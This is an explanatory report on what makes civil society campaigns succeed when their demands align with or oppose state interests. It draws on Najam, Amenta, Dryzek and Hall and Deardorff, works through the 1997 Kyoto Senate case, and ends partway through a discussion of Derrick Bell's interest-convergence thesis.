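# When civil society campaigns win: alignment with and opposition to state interests

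## What a campaign is and what counts as winning

A civil society campaign is a sustained, organised effort by groups outside government and business to obtain a stated change in policy or conduct. Campaigners have sought votes for women, pensions for the old, limits on whaling and bans on particular weapons. Some campaigns ask a government for things that serve its own aims, while others ask it to give up something it treats as vital, such as a military advantage or a source of revenue. Sociologists and political scientists have studied for decades which campaigns succeed, and they still disagree about how much campaigns matter. The disagreement is hard to settle while people define "campaign" and "win" differently.

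### Campaign, state and venue

The groups that run campaigns belong to what the policy scholar Adil Najam calls the citizen sector. *Citizen Organizations as Policy Entrepreneurs* (Najam, 2000) divides institutions into those of the Prince, the Merchant and the Citizen. The Prince (the state) keeps social order through authority and coercion. The Merchant produces goods and services for profit. Citizens' organisations form around shared values and try to bring about a particular vision of society. This definition covers both Greenpeace and a village association that digs wells, so not every civil society organisation campaigns. Najam lists four roles for such groups: monitoring officials, advocating policies, trying out new ways of doing things, and providing services. Campaigning is mostly advocacy, with a good deal of monitoring.

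The definition excludes business lobbies, even when they resemble campaigners. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) leaves out the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Medical Association because the people these groups represent already have political power.

A campaign is also smaller than a movement. Giugni's *Was It Worth the Effort?* (1998) uses the political scientist Sidney Tarrow's definition of movements as sustained challenges to powerholders on behalf of a disadvantaged population. A movement can last for decades and contain many campaigns. The American civil rights movement ran bus boycotts, sit-ins, freedom rides and marches with various demands between 1954 and 1968. Greenpeace's 1995 boycott of Shell, over the company's plan to dispose of the Brent Spar oil installation in the North Sea, had one demand and took a few weeks.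 Campaigns are a useful unit of study because they have a stated demand, and an observer can check later whether anybody met it.

The state is different from the government of the day. In *How Social Movements Matter* (1999, edited by Giugni, McAdam and Tilly), Edwin Amenta and Michael Young define states as sets of political, military, judicial and bureaucratic organisations that hold authority and coercive control over the people of a territory. A government, in the narrow sense, is the group of people currently in charge of those organisations. Armies, courts and tax offices mostly remain when the government changes.

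Colombia shows why campaigners should distinguish a president's hostility from a state interest, which is an aim that the state pursues whoever is in office. President Álvaro Uribe, in office from 2002 to 2010, publicly discredited the country's nonprofit groups, and his relations with human rights organisations were especially bad. Relations calmed under his successor Juan Manuel Santos, who had been Uribe's defence minister, according to *Government and the Nonprofit Sector in Latin America* (Appe and Layton, 2016). Much of the hostility went with one president, so a group could hope to outlast it, but waiting does not help against a state interest.

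A venue is a body with the power to decide a demand, such as a legislature, a court, a regulatory agency, a state government or a treaty conference. Amenta and colleagues point out that executives, legislators, administrators and judges make the decisions, and that no campaign controls them. Where a constitution divides power among many such bodies, campaigns have more places to press their demands and opponents have more places to block them. Strength in one setting may not carry over to another. The Townsend Plan, an American organisation that demanded pensions of $200 a month for older people, quickly gained almost a million members in 1934. Its leaders were good at recruiting but could not present coherent testimony in Congress.

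### Shared aims, different methods

A campaign's tactics don't show whether it shares the government's aims. A group that marches and sues may want exactly what officials want but disagree with them over methods. Sitting on advisory committees doesn't prove that a group agrees with the government either.

Najam (2000), in *The Four C's of Government Third Sector‐Government Relations*, asks whether a group and a government have similar ends and, separately, whether they prefer similar means. The two answers together give four possible relations, which the table illustrates with an invented example of a clean-air group dealing with an environment ministry.

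| Relation | Ends | Means | Invented illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Similar | Similar | Both want cleaner air, and the group runs monitoring stations for the ministry |
| Complementarity | Similar | Different | Both want cleaner air; the ministry drafts rules while the group pickets factories |
| Co-optation | Different | Similar | Both favour public consultations; the group wants a plant closed and the ministry wants the complaints to stop |
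| Confrontation | Different | Different | The group sues to close the plant and the ministry sends police to keep it open |

Co-optation usually means that officials give a group access or recognition in return for softer demands, and the group does not get the change it sought. Najam uses the term more broadly. According to Rymsza and Zimmer's *Embeddedness of Nonprofit Organizations*, he holds that nonprofits also try to co-opt governments by influencing bureaucrats' views.

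Dennis Young, who writes on the economics of nonprofits, proposed a different scheme in the same year, mainly with service providers in mind. In his supplementary relation, nonprofits supply public goods that people want and the government does not provide. In the complementary relation, the government pays and nonprofits deliver. In the adversarial relation, nonprofits press the government to change policy and to answer to the public. (Young's "complementary" refers to who pays for a service, while Najam's "complementarity" refers to shared ends.) Young does not treat the three as exclusive, and a country can move between them. Appe and Layton describe such shifts in Ecuador, where nonprofits mostly filled gaps left by a weak state in the 1980s. Environmental, indigenous and women's movements brought adversarial relations in the 1990s and 2000s. President Rafael Correa's decrees of 2008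 and 2013 then imposed registration rules that Appe and Layton read as attempts at co-optation.

Young's adversarial category includes every campaign that puts pressure on officials, whether or not the officials welcome the demand. Najam's scheme is therefore the better starting point for asking when campaigns win against a state's interests. In the March on Washington of August 1963, for example, between 200,000 and 500,000 people marched in support of a civil rights bill that President Kennedy himself had sent to Congress in June. The authorities were still worried enough about a riot to put 15,000 paratroopers on alert. Officials within a state rarely all want the same thing, and in Najam's terms the march was complementarity with the White House but confrontation with the members of Congress who meant to defeat the bill.

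Rymsza and Zimmer criticize Najam's scheme as descriptive and unconnected to any theory of why nonprofits exist, which makes it hard to develop further. A bigger problem for this report is that the scheme doesn't measure how much an end matters to the state. Disputes over a bird reserve and a nuclear arsenal both count as confrontation. This report therefore uses a second pair of terms. An aligned campaign demands something that serves a state interest as officials understand it. An opposed campaign demands something that would set back a core state interest, again as officials understand it. A core interest is roughly one whose neglect would threaten the state itself. Many campaigns are neither aligned nor opposed.

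Both schemes also assume a government that lets independent groups exist. In *Beyond the Partnership Paradigm*, Toepler, Zimmer and colleagues (2023) work towards a longer list of relations, drawing on research into repression as well as partnership.

### What counts as a win

The sociologist William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest*, the classic attempt to measure success, studied 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945. As Giugni recounts, Gamson asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice for the people it claimed to represent, and whether those people gained new advantages. A group can achieve either without the other. Officials may meet with its leaders but change nothing, or they may grant its demand while still refusing to talk to the people who made it.

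Later researchers found both measures awkward. Democratic governments recognise most groups routinely, so acceptance is weak evidence of success there. Gamson measured "new advantages" against the group's own goals. By that standard, a radical group nearly always fails, even if it transforms a country, and a group that asks for almost nothing and gets it succeeds.

Amenta and Young's answer, in the volume by Giugni and colleagues, is to look at collective benefits: goods that reach everyone in the group a campaign speaks for, including people who never joined. They rank these by how long they last and how much they change:

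- At the bottom is the one-off decision, such as the early payment in 1936 of a bonus that American veterans of the First World War were due to receive in 1945.
- A law that keeps paying out, such as a public pension, is worth more, because opponents now have to mount a challenge to stop it.
- Most valuable is a change that makes all later campaigning easier. The right to vote is the standard example.

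Access for a group's leaders does not count as a benefit on this view unless it leads to one.

By the standard of stated goals, the Townsend Plan failed, because Congress never enacted its $200 pension. The newer approach also counts the old-age benefits that came with the Social Security Act, possibly in part because of the Townsend movement. Amenta later credited the movement with a large effect on pension policy where political conditions favoured it. A drawback of the newer approach is that the researcher must decide who the beneficiaries are and what is good for them. This is easy enough for pensioners, but Amenta and Young say they are less sure about animal rights campaigns, where the beneficiaries could be either the animals or the people who love them.

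A simpler definition is enough for comparing many campaigns. A policy win is the adoption of all, or a stated part, of what a campaign asked for. This definition requires no judgement about anyone's true interests, but it must specify the stage of policymaking. Amenta and colleagues identify four stages: getting an issue onto the agenda, writing the content of a proposal, passing it, and implementing it. Campaigners can win at one stage and lose at the next. Several of the studies that Amenta and colleagues review find that protest has the most effect at the agenda stage. A hearing in Congress is a real but small gain. Campaigners can also lose ground after a policy passes because, as Najam notes, officials often remake it while carrying it out. Some of the best-documented work by campaigners comes after adoption, such as when Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund recorded and publicised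 violations of the Antarctic Treaty System. Anyone who reports that a campaign "won" should say whether it won a hearing, a bill, a law or an enforced law.

### Winning and making a difference

None of this shows that the campaign caused the win. A campaign's influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A campaign can win without having had any influence, or lose despite having had some.

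Amenta and colleagues cite a case from the sociologist John Skrentny's work. When the US Labor Department wrote its affirmative action regulations, Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians benefited, although the organisations representing them had made little effort to bring this about. White ethnic groups did make the effort but got nothing, because of how policymakers saw them. Someone who looked only at who gained would have wrongly credited the organisations representing the first three groups with skill. Influence can also be negative, when a campaign provokes a backlash or more policing.

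An invented example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose a country has seen 100 campaigns, 40 aligned with state interests and 60 opposed to them, and that we know which policies would have passed if nobody had campaigned.

| Invented figures | Aligned | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | 40 | 60 |
| Policy wins | 24 | 6 |
| Win rate | 60% | 10% |
| Wins that would have come anyway | 20 | 1 |
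| Wins owed to the campaign | 4 | 5 |
| Campaigns' own effect | 10 points | about 8 points |

The campaigns' own effect is the win rate minus the rate at which the policy would have passed without them. For aligned campaigns, that is 60% (24/40) minus 50% (20/40), or 10 percentage points. For opposed campaigns, it is 10% (6/60) minus 1.7% (1/60), or about 8 points. Aligned campaigns therefore win six times as often, but campaigning raises the chance of success almost as much for opposed ones. Campaigning also caused a larger share of the opposed wins (five of six) than of the aligned wins (four of 24).

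The figures are made up, so they show only that a high win rate is compatible with low influence. Finding out whether real campaigns follow this pattern would take real data. The calculation also assumes that no campaign backfired and that "would have passed anyway" has a yes-or-no answer. If two of the 16 losing aligned campaigns had caused the defeat of bills that would otherwise have passed, the aligned effect would drop from 10 points to 5. A campaign may also bring a law forward by ten years, or get a strong version where a weak one was coming, and a table like this would count neither as an effect.

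### Estimating what would have happened anyway

In practice, observers can't see which wins would have happened without the campaign. They have to estimate this, and none of the three main methods is very good.

One method is process tracing, which follows a decision step by step through documents, testimony, news accounts and memoirs. Amenta and colleagues say a convincing account must show that the campaigners changed the plans of political leaders, the content of a proposal, the votes of legislators whose support was needed, or the speed or manner of implementation. Giugni warns that even in the Brent Spar case, which looks easy, one cannot rule out in advance that someone else, such as a politician, persuaded Shell in private. Greenpeace had called a boycott, German drivers had avoided Shell's petrol stations and sales had fallen before the company dropped its plan.

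The cause of the Civil Rights Act is much harder to establish. The Act became law on 2 July 1964, less than a year after the march. In the introduction to the volume by Giugni and colleagues, Marco Giugni asks whether the march, the sit-ins or the movement as a whole produced it, or whether politicians in Congress acted from conviction or calculation. The order of events alone cannot settle this, because it fits each of these explanations.

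Researchers can instead compare similar cases that differ in the campaign, such as two countries, two American states, or two campaigns in one place. The comparison is only as good as the match between the cases, and the match is often poor because the conditions that help a campaign grow can also help bring about the outcome it wants. Giugni's account of East Germany in 1989 gives an example. In January of that year, 150 to 200 people turned out for a commemorative march in Leipzig. From mid-October the Monday marches drew between 110,000 and 450,000, and the regime fell. But Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union and the cracks in the communist alliance had weakened the regime, and Giugni suggests that without those changes the protests might not have grown so large. Something similar probably happens often with aligned campaigns, since people are readier to organise when they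 sense that officials already lean their way. Part of the difference between a place with a campaign and a place without one will then be due to how officials already leaned.

Researchers try to deal with this by using statistical controls. They collect data on many states, counties or years, measure the campaign alongside other likely causes (such as which party held power and what the public thought), and estimate the campaign's effect with those causes held constant. This method can only account for causes that someone has measured. Researchers seldom have a measure of what officials privately intended to do anyway, which is what they most need to know to tell aligned campaigns from opposed ones.

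The choice of cases also distorts the findings. Amenta and colleagues collected 45 articles published between 2001 and 2009 in leading journals, covering 54 movements or movement organisations. In all but four of the 54, researchers found at least one positive link between a movement and a political outcome. This is weaker evidence that movements work than it appears, because 31 of the 54 analyses concerned five American movement families, all among the six that the *New York Times* covered most in the twentieth century. Only 3 of 24 analyses showed weak or no influence for the three most-covered movements in the sample (labour, African American civil rights and feminism), compared with 13 of 30 for the rest, including one that showed a negative effect. Forty of the 54 analyses looked at a single policy, and few covered all the laws a movement cared about.

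So the published record over-represents well-known movements, which also do better. It is unclear which way the causation runs, since newspapers may well have covered these movements heavily because they were getting results. Amenta and his colleagues conclude that the largest movements have had some political effects, but that nobody has shown whether movements in general are effective. Frances Fox Piven credits movements with most important political change, while Theda Skocpol and Paul Burstein think they rarely matter much compared with parties and other institutions.

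Choosing cases by their fame would also mislead in the invented country. A historian who wrote only about its 30 wins would find that 24 were aligned and might advise every campaigner to ask for what the state already wants. A historian who preferred upsets would write about the six opposed wins, and readers who had never heard of the 54 opposed campaigns that lost would conclude that determined protest can beat any government. Researchers can avoid both errors by choosing cases before knowing how they turned out. Gamson did roughly that with his 53 groups, which he sampled to represent all American challengers, but his sample covers one country and stops in 1945.

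## What a state's interests are

Sorting campaigns into aligned and opposed before knowing their outcomes requires a way to identify a state's interests. A state pursues some aims whoever is in office, and some of these matter much more than others. Many states have looked after historic buildings for a century or more, but none would collapse if it stopped. A core state interest is one whose neglect would threaten the state's security, order, revenue, economy or acceptance by its citizens.

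Those five items follow a theory that the political theorist John Dryzek and several co-authors developed to explain why environmentalists had achieved more in some countries than in others. *Green States and Social Movements* (Dryzek, Downes and colleagues, 2003) presents it at length.

### Dryzek's theory of state imperatives

The theory starts from the premise that every state has to perform certain functions in order to last. Dryzek and his co-authors call these functions imperatives. White (2018), in *Renewable Energy*, gives their list of five:

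1. Domestic order, meaning control within the state's own borders.
2. Survival, meaning defence against threats from outside.
3. Revenue, which pays for the first two.
4. Economic growth, which Marxists call accumulation.
5. Legitimation, the need to keep citizens' acceptance of the state's rule. In practice this has mostly meant a welfare state that protects people from the instability and inequality of capitalism.

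The next premise is that officials resist demands that threaten these functions, even when nobody bribes or lobbies them. In *Designs for Environmental Discourse Revisited*, Dryzek describes how this works for economic growth. If a policy threatens profits, companies invest less and the economy turns down. Officials who expect a downturn abandon the policy before trying it. Dryzek suggests that this may be why governments did so little about climate change, including those that had agreed to emission cuts in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol.

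On this account, a movement reaches the centre of the state only if it can attach its defining aim to one of the imperatives. A movement that can't may still get meetings, committee seats and some laws, but it will keep running into limits.

This conclusion is about which movements change a state's basic priorities, a much larger achievement than winning a single law. Many demands neither serve nor threaten an imperative. Dryzek accepts that cheap environmental programmes with clear benefits hardly disturb business confidence, so officials have no structural reason to refuse them. Applying the theory to single campaigns means assuming that whatever keeps a movement out of the state's core will also defeat its individual demands. That is plausible for a demand to close every coal mine, but much less so for a demand to protect one marsh.

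### The middle class and organised labour

*Environmental Transformation of the State* (Dryzek, Hunold and colleagues, 2002) bases its argument mainly on two historical cases, in which movements that had once confronted the state ended up at its core.

The absolutist monarchies of early modern Europe had only the first three imperatives. They needed money to pay soldiers and keep order at home. The rising middle class of merchants and manufacturers wanted profits and opposed rule by monarchs and aristocrats. Its pursuit of profit proved compatible with the state's need for money, because a growing economy yields more tax without higher rates. Officials came to pursue growth in the state's own interest, and the liberal capitalist state emerged.

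The struggles of organised labour later threatened the stability of the capitalist state, whose leaders eventually conceded wider voting rights and social welfare. Workers wanted economic security, and the state needed workers to accept the system, so legitimation became another state interest. Hausknost (2019), in *The environmental state and the glass ceiling of transformation*, adds that the welfare state could last because it also supported growth. Workers with secure incomes bought cars and other consumer goods.

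Growth became a state imperative only after the middle class began to press for it, so a state's core interests can expand, and a movement that starts out opposed to them can end up aligned. The labour case suggests that a movement can also gain influence through disruption, even if it shares few aims with the state. Workers could stop production and disturb public order, so refusing their demands came to threaten functions that officials already cared about.

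The two cases are weak evidence, though, because both movements succeeded, and historians can nearly always find some state need that a successful movement served. A proper test would include movements that attached themselves to a state imperative and still lost, and any that succeeded without doing so.

### Environmentalism in four countries

The comparison of environmentalism in the United States, Norway, Germany and the United Kingdom comes closer to a test because it includes a failure. It covers these four countries because each treats organised groups differently. States can be inclusive, letting a wide range of groups seek influence, or exclusive, letting only a few do so. They can also be active, concerning themselves with which groups exist and what they want, or passive, leaving that alone.

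In *The State and the Global Ecological Crisis*, Carchidi reviews a book in which two of the authors summarise their findings, and reports what became of each movement. The table combines these outcomes with the policy rankings from the 2003 book.

| Country | Treatment of groups | Policy record to about 2003 | What became of the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Passively inclusive | Pioneer around 1970, later a laggard | Had access, but government effectively ignored it |
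| Norway | Actively inclusive | Overtook the United States | Helped to green the economy, with radical options shut out |
| Germany | Passively exclusive | Leader by the early 2000s | Stayed in opposition and influenced policy |
| United Kingdom | Actively exclusive | Laggard throughout | Easily placated |

The American lead came from major laws that Congress passed between 1970 and 1974 on air and water pollution, pesticides, endangered species and drinking water. President Richard Nixon had close ties to industry and little personal enthusiasm for them. According to White, Dryzek and his co-authors see Nixon's cooperation as a political concession. The civil rights movement, the anti-war movement and the counterculture were pressing the government at once, and environmental laws were easier to grant than most of what those movements wanted. In the theory's terms, environmentalists had linked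 their cause to the state's interest in legitimation.

The attachment didn't last. Industry lobbying defeated President Jimmy Carter's environmental initiatives in the late 1970s, and President Ronald Reagan weakened the regulators in the 1980s. By then American politicians were mostly arguing about whether environmental rules cost too much. In northern Europe, meanwhile, officials took up ecological modernisation, the idea that environmental protection and economic growth support each other. On this view, pollution is wasted material, and companies can make money selling equipment that reduces it. Environmentalists there could therefore attach their aims to growth. Dryzek thinks the United States fell behind because it lacked this idea, which left environmental aims in too intense a conflict with the economic imperative.

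American environmentalists still had plenty of access to government after they stopped getting results. They celebrated when Bill Clinton took office in 1993 with Al Gore, a well-known environmentalist, as vice-president, and when environmentalists received posts in the administration. But White quotes Dryzek and his co-authors as judging Clinton's first two years among the least environmentally productive in decades. In *Political Strategies of American Environmentalism*, Schlosberg and Dryzek therefore also consider strategies other than inclusion, such as opposition from outside government, or a mixture of inclusion and opposition.

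In the 1980s, West German governments cancelled nuclear power projects and adopted increasingly green policies, even though anti-nuclear groups had no access to policymaking. Norway's environmentalists had access, but won only changes that suited a growing economy. Britain's environmentalists had little access and achieved little, and small concessions were enough to quieten them.

One of the two open states did well and the other fell behind, and the same is true of the two closed ones, so access by itself predicted very little. Access may even have a drawback, since admitted groups tend to moderate their positions, as *The Perils of Political Inclusion* (2003) describes. *Green Political Theory and the State* (Hunold and Dryzek, 2002) concludes that working through the state makes sense in some countries and confrontation in others, depending on how the state is structured.

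The comparison is much less convincing on why the countries differed. The four countries differ in many ways, some of which suggest explanations that don't depend on state imperatives. Germany's proportional voting system gave the Green Party seats in the federal parliament from 1983 and places in the cabinet from 1998, while Britain's system gave the Greens no seat in the House of Commons until 2010. Ecological modernisation is also hard to establish as a cause, because greener laws and officials' talk of green growth tend to appear together, and either could produce the other. The ranking has also dated. In 2008 Britain, the supposed laggard, became the first country to write a long-term, legally binding emissions target into national law.

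### How to identify interests beforehand

The theory becomes circular if researchers infer a state's interests from outcomes, because it then fits any result. Congress passed the American environmental laws of the early 1970s, so a theorist can say that environmentalists had linked their cause to the state's interest in legitimation. If Congress had voted the laws down, the same theorist could have said that they threatened the state's interest in growth.

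Legitimation is the most problematic of these interests. Hausknost argues that any new demand on a democratic state has to come through the legitimation imperative, because legitimation can cover every possible social demand. If that's right, every popular campaign serves a core state interest by definition, and it's impossible to test whether serving one helps a campaign win.

A narrower reading of legitimation avoids this. A president who fears losing the next election has a personal and party interest in passing a popular law. The state's own interest in legitimation arises only when officials have reason to fear that citizens will stop accepting its rule, for example by refusing taxes or conscription. The usual account of 1970 looks weaker by this standard. Americans ranked the environment among the top ten national problems in every year of Nixon's presidency, which shows that action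 was popular. The riots and draft resistance of those years were better evidence of a threat to the state's authority, but they concerned race and the Vietnam War. Dryzek's side could reply that environmental laws bought goodwill from some of the same people, but they would need evidence that officials were thinking this way at the time.

Researchers can guard against circularity by fixing a state's interests in advance, with a procedure like this one:

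1. Write down the demand, the state, the venue that will decide and a cut-off date. The cut-off must fall before the decision, and preferably before the campaign began, so that the campaign hasn't already altered the evidence.
2. Collect four kinds of evidence from before the cut-off. Budgets show what successive governments kept paying for, especially in years when they were cutting other things. Doctrine, such as defence reviews and economic plans, shows how officials rank their aims. Statutes show which duties bind whoever holds office. Officials' statements show what they expect a policy to do, and private statements are worth more than speeches.
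3. Count an aim as a state interest only if at least two of the four kinds of evidence support it and it survived a change of governing party. In a one-party state, use a change of leader.
4. Count the interest as core only if officials themselves linked its neglect to danger for the state's security, order, revenue, economy or acceptance by citizens.
5. Ask what officials expected the demand to do to that interest, and by how much. Record the campaign as aligned, opposed or neither before looking up the result.

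The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and each kind of evidence can mislead. Farm subsidies survive under every government in many countries, but this may reflect farmers' lobbying more than any need of the state. Officials write doctrine partly to impress foreigners and their own finance ministries. In famous cases, nobody can forget the outcome, so it helps to have a second person who doesn't know the case classify the same documents. Despite these problems, the procedure can test the theory, because finding that opposed campaigns win as often as aligned ones would count against it.

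### When officials disagree

Officials often disagree, as they did over the civil rights bill in 1963, so a state may not have the single set of interests assumed so far. In 1972 Nixon vetoed the main water pollution bill because of its cost, and Congress passed it over his veto. To stop industry from capturing the Environmental Protection Agency, Congress had also placed it under laws that forced it to act. Reagan then put people hostile to environmental regulation in charge of the agency, so it is hard to say what the American state's interest in the agency was in 1981.

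Campaigners can win by exploiting such divisions without serving any imperative. Dryzek retells a case in which environmentalists from the western states joined eastern coal producers to press for a rule requiring every coal-fired power station to clean its emissions with scrubbers, even if it burned low-sulphur western coal. The rule protected eastern mines by removing western coal's main advantage. It also kept western skies clear, while the East stayed polluted. The environmentalists had allied with an industry that had supporters in Congress, and no core interest of the state required the rule.

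Banaszak argues in *The Women's Movement Inside and Outside the State* that movements and states overlap, which makes it harder to tell insiders from outsiders. A feminist civil servant, for example, may be both a campaigner and an official.

One answer is that imperatives bind the state as a whole, which must still pay its army whichever ministry wins an argument. That may hold over decades, but it doesn't help much with a particular decision, especially as the imperatives can conflict. Welfare spending, for example, serves legitimation but drains revenue. Hausknost says that parliaments and bargaining systems usually reconcile such conflicts, but neither his account nor the theory includes a rule for which side prevails.

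It is better to classify each demand separately for every venue that can decide or block it. If a bill suits the environment ministry but alarms the treasury, its prospects depend on which of them has a veto. This makes the classification messier, because one campaign may count as aligned in a legislature and opposed in a president's office, but a single classification would hide that disagreement.

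### Whether campaigners can change a state's interests

The procedure also treats interests as fixed up to the cut-off date. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), argue that campaigners can change them. They studied networks of activists who work across borders on human rights, the environment and violence against women. These networks supply information that governments lack or would rather hide, and present old practices in a new light. Keck and Sikkink argue that this sometimes leads officials to see their country's interests differently. Scholars call this approach constructivist because it holds that people construct interests from ideas about what their country is and how it should behave.

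These networks sometimes rely on plain pressure. If a government releases political prisoners because a foreign parliament has threatened to cut off aid, its interests are the same as before, but repression now puts that aid at risk. Networks go further when they change officials' beliefs about how to achieve their aims. Officials who accepted ecological modernisation, for example, wanted growth as much as ever but now believed that cleaner industry would help them get it. The most ambitious constructivist claim is that the aims themselves change, so that officials come to value clean rivers or human rights even when this means somewhat less growth or security.

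Only the last of these contradicts the idea of a stable core of interests. Persuasion about means is consistent with it, because a campaign counts as aligned or opposed according to how officials understand its demand, and the classification changes when their understanding does.

Timing can help distinguish these processes. Suppose a finance ministry calls emission cuts ruinous, then calls them profitable five years later. If its forecasts changed after campaigners presented new studies and before the government changed its policy, persuasion is a reasonable guess. If the policy changed first, the ministry was probably justifying a decision it had already made. Falling solar panel prices could also change the forecasts without any persuasion.

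White looked for this kind of argument in newspapers and online news from California and Germany between 2000 and 2017. Both campaigners and policymakers used the language of state imperatives to justify changes in renewable energy policy. This shows that both groups thought such arguments worth making, but not that the arguments worked. White chose two places that had already succeeded with renewable energy, and campaigners in places that failed may have made the same case.

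Dryzek and his co-authors hoped for a deeper change and suggested that environmental conservation could become a new core interest, growing out of the economic and legitimation imperatives as earlier additions had grown out of older ones. White concludes more modestly that if a sixth imperative is emerging at all, it is to secure natural resources and does not include protecting nature for its own sake.

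Hausknost doubts that a sixth imperative is possible. States have only added functions that fitted the existing ones, and an economy that consumed much less would mean fewer jobs and less tax. States have dealt well with pollution that citizens can see and smell. From about 1965 to 1990, the rich democracies cleaned up much of their smog and many of their rivers, which relieved the political pressure. Greenhouse gases cause harm later and often far away, so they produced less pressure, and governments mostly avoided measures that would restrict how people live.

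This gives a more precise prediction than the original theory. Campaigns for cleaner surroundings should do well, and campaigns that require voters to drive, fly or buy less should do badly. Worsening fires and floods might change that by making voters experience the damage directly. But Hausknost warns that frightened voters may ask for protection from the effects of climate change before they ask for emission cuts.

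### Emission cuts in the United States, 1997

The demand for binding cuts in greenhouse gases shows how the procedure works. In December 1997 negotiators in Kyoto agreed that the United States would reduce its emissions to an average of 7% below their 1990 level over 2008 to 2012. Environmental groups had wanted at least a binding cut of this kind. The deciding venue was the US Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote. A suitable cut-off for the evidence is the end of November 1997, just before the Kyoto conference. Climate campaigning had begun years earlier, so the evidence isn't entirely free of its influence.

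| Evidence | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Budget | In 1993 Clinton proposed a broad tax on the energy content of fuels. After resistance in the Senate, Congress passed only a 4.3-cent rise in the tax on a gallon of motor fuel. |
| Doctrine | The national security strategy of 1997 named economic prosperity as one of three core objectives. |
| Statute | The Employment Act of 1946 committed the federal government to promoting maximum employment and production. Congress renewed the commitment in 1978. |
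| Officials' statements | In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the US economy, or that bound rich countries without also binding developing ones. |

The doctrine and the statute show that economic growth was a state interest and had outlasted several changes of governing party. Neither document concerns climate campaigns, which is useful because evidence of a state's interest should not depend on what campaigners demand. Growth meets the test for a core interest almost by definition, since the economy is on the list. Officials had also considered it dangerous to neglect growth since the Depression of the 1930s.

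Officials disagreed about how emission cuts would affect growth. Clinton presented environmental protection as a source of jobs and new industries, so the demand for cuts was arguably aligned with state interests as the White House saw them. Senators warned in their resolution of lost jobs, trade disadvantages and higher energy costs. The fate of the energy tax four years earlier suggests that these worries were at least partly sincere.

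The classification is therefore "opposed" in the Senate and "disputed" in the White House. The Senate could block the treaty, so the theory predicts defeat. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

One correct prediction is weak support for the theory, particularly when the outcome is already known. The unanimous vote is also hard to interpret because it combined two complaints. Some senators may have objected to the cost of any cuts, while others may have objected only to China and India being exempt. The label "opposed" therefore applies to the treaty on offer in 1997, and a treaty that bound every large economy would need to be assessed separately by the same procedure.

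## Campaigns that serve government aims

An aligned campaign asks for roughly what officials already want, but officials often fail to pursue their own aims. They run short of staff, or another ministry blocks them, and campaigners can help with both problems.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

In 1963 a study of American trade policy by Raymond Bauer, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Lewis Dexter found that lobbyists spent most of their effort on legislators who already agreed with them. Later researchers have mostly confirmed this. If lobbyists were trying to buy votes or change minds, they would do better to approach undecided legislators. The sums involved also seem too small to buy votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) cites an estimate that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by adding only $180 to their campaign contributions, and remarks that legislators were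 practically giving their votes away at that price.

Their own explanation is that lobbyists subsidise their allies' work. A legislator cares about many issues, has too few staff to work on all of them, and gets little done on any issue without effort. A lobbyist works on only a few issues, knows them well, and can therefore supply policy analysis, political intelligence (such as a count of likely votes) and labour, such as drafting amendments and speeches. The legislator wants the same things as before but can now do more about them.

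How a group helps a legislator affects how much its cause gains. Suppose a legislator's staff have 100 hours and always devote a tenth of their own time to clean air. If a clean-air group spends ten hours writing a speech that she was going to give anyway, her staff have the equivalent of 110 hours. Clean air then gets 11 hours, one more than before, and the other nine hours go to the legislator's other priorities. If the group instead offers an hour of work on clean air for every hour that her staff put in, it adds ten hours to their ten. Clean air then gets 20 hours, a gain of ten for the same amount of work by the group.

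Hall and Deardorff call the second arrangement a matching grant. They think it describes real lobbying better, because lobbyists need a legislator to propose amendments and bargain with colleagues. In practice, staff may also drop other work to take up the offer, advancing clean air at the expense of something else the legislator cares about.

Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts that groups will work most with their strongest allies, especially those who run committees, and seldom with undecided legislators. It also predicts that groups without money or large memberships can still gain access if they have useful knowledge. This fits public interest groups, which often have little to offer at election time but a good reputation for research. However, Hall and Deardorff built the theory to explain patterns that researchers had already found, so its fit with those patterns is only modest support.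 The theory also predicts that allies will work harder, but not that they will win. A campaign that drafts an excellent bill for a sympathetic senator may have no influence if most other senators oppose it.

Campaigners can also help after a policy passes, when officials have to carry it out. The education ministry in the Philippines wanted textbooks to reach schools but couldn't watch every delivery. *Pathways towards power shifts* (Fox, Robinson and Hossain, 2023) describes how education officials trained civic groups to monitor the deliveries. The groups reached 80% of school districts at their peak and reduced losses in transit.

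Other groups strengthen one part of the government against another. In 1979, under an authoritarian regime, Mexican anti-poverty officials set up a national network of village food stores, with regional councils of villagers to oversee it. Some of these officials hoped that the councils would stop local elites from siphoning off the food. Just over a decade later, the Finance Ministry proposed to abolish the programme. The councils, like the food agency, wanted to keep it, and their allies in Congress helped to block the proposal.

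### Interest convergence and the Cold War

The legal scholar Derrick Bell made a much stronger claim about aligned campaigns: that Black Americans win equality only when white Americans also gain from it. This idea, known as interest convergence, comes from Bell (1980), in *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Black Americans had been challenging school segregation for about a century before the Supreme Court ruled against it in *Brown* in 1954. Earlier courts had only ordered that Black schools be made equal. The harm to Black children was not new, so it can't explain why the Court changed course when it did.
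2. Some white people opposed segregation on moral grounds, but too few to bring about reform by themselves. Bell thinks the same was true of slavery.
3. By 1954, white policymakers had practical reasons to want segregation gone. It embarrassed the United States in its contest with communist countries for the support of the developing world. It angered Black veterans, who had come home from the Second World War to discrimination and violence. It also held back industry in the South.
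4. The Court therefore acted when the interests of Black and white Americans coincided, and courts will in general grant racial equality only on that condition.
5. Courts will stop short of remedies that threaten the status of middle- and upper-class white people. Bell's main evidence is a series of rulings from the 1970s. In *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), for example, the Court limited judges' power to include white suburbs in a desegregation plan for a largely Black city.

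Bell admitted that his three practical reasons might not seem enough to explain such an important decision. He gave some evidence for each but did not search government archives. The legal historian Mary Dudziak searched them and found a good deal of support for the Cold War explanation.

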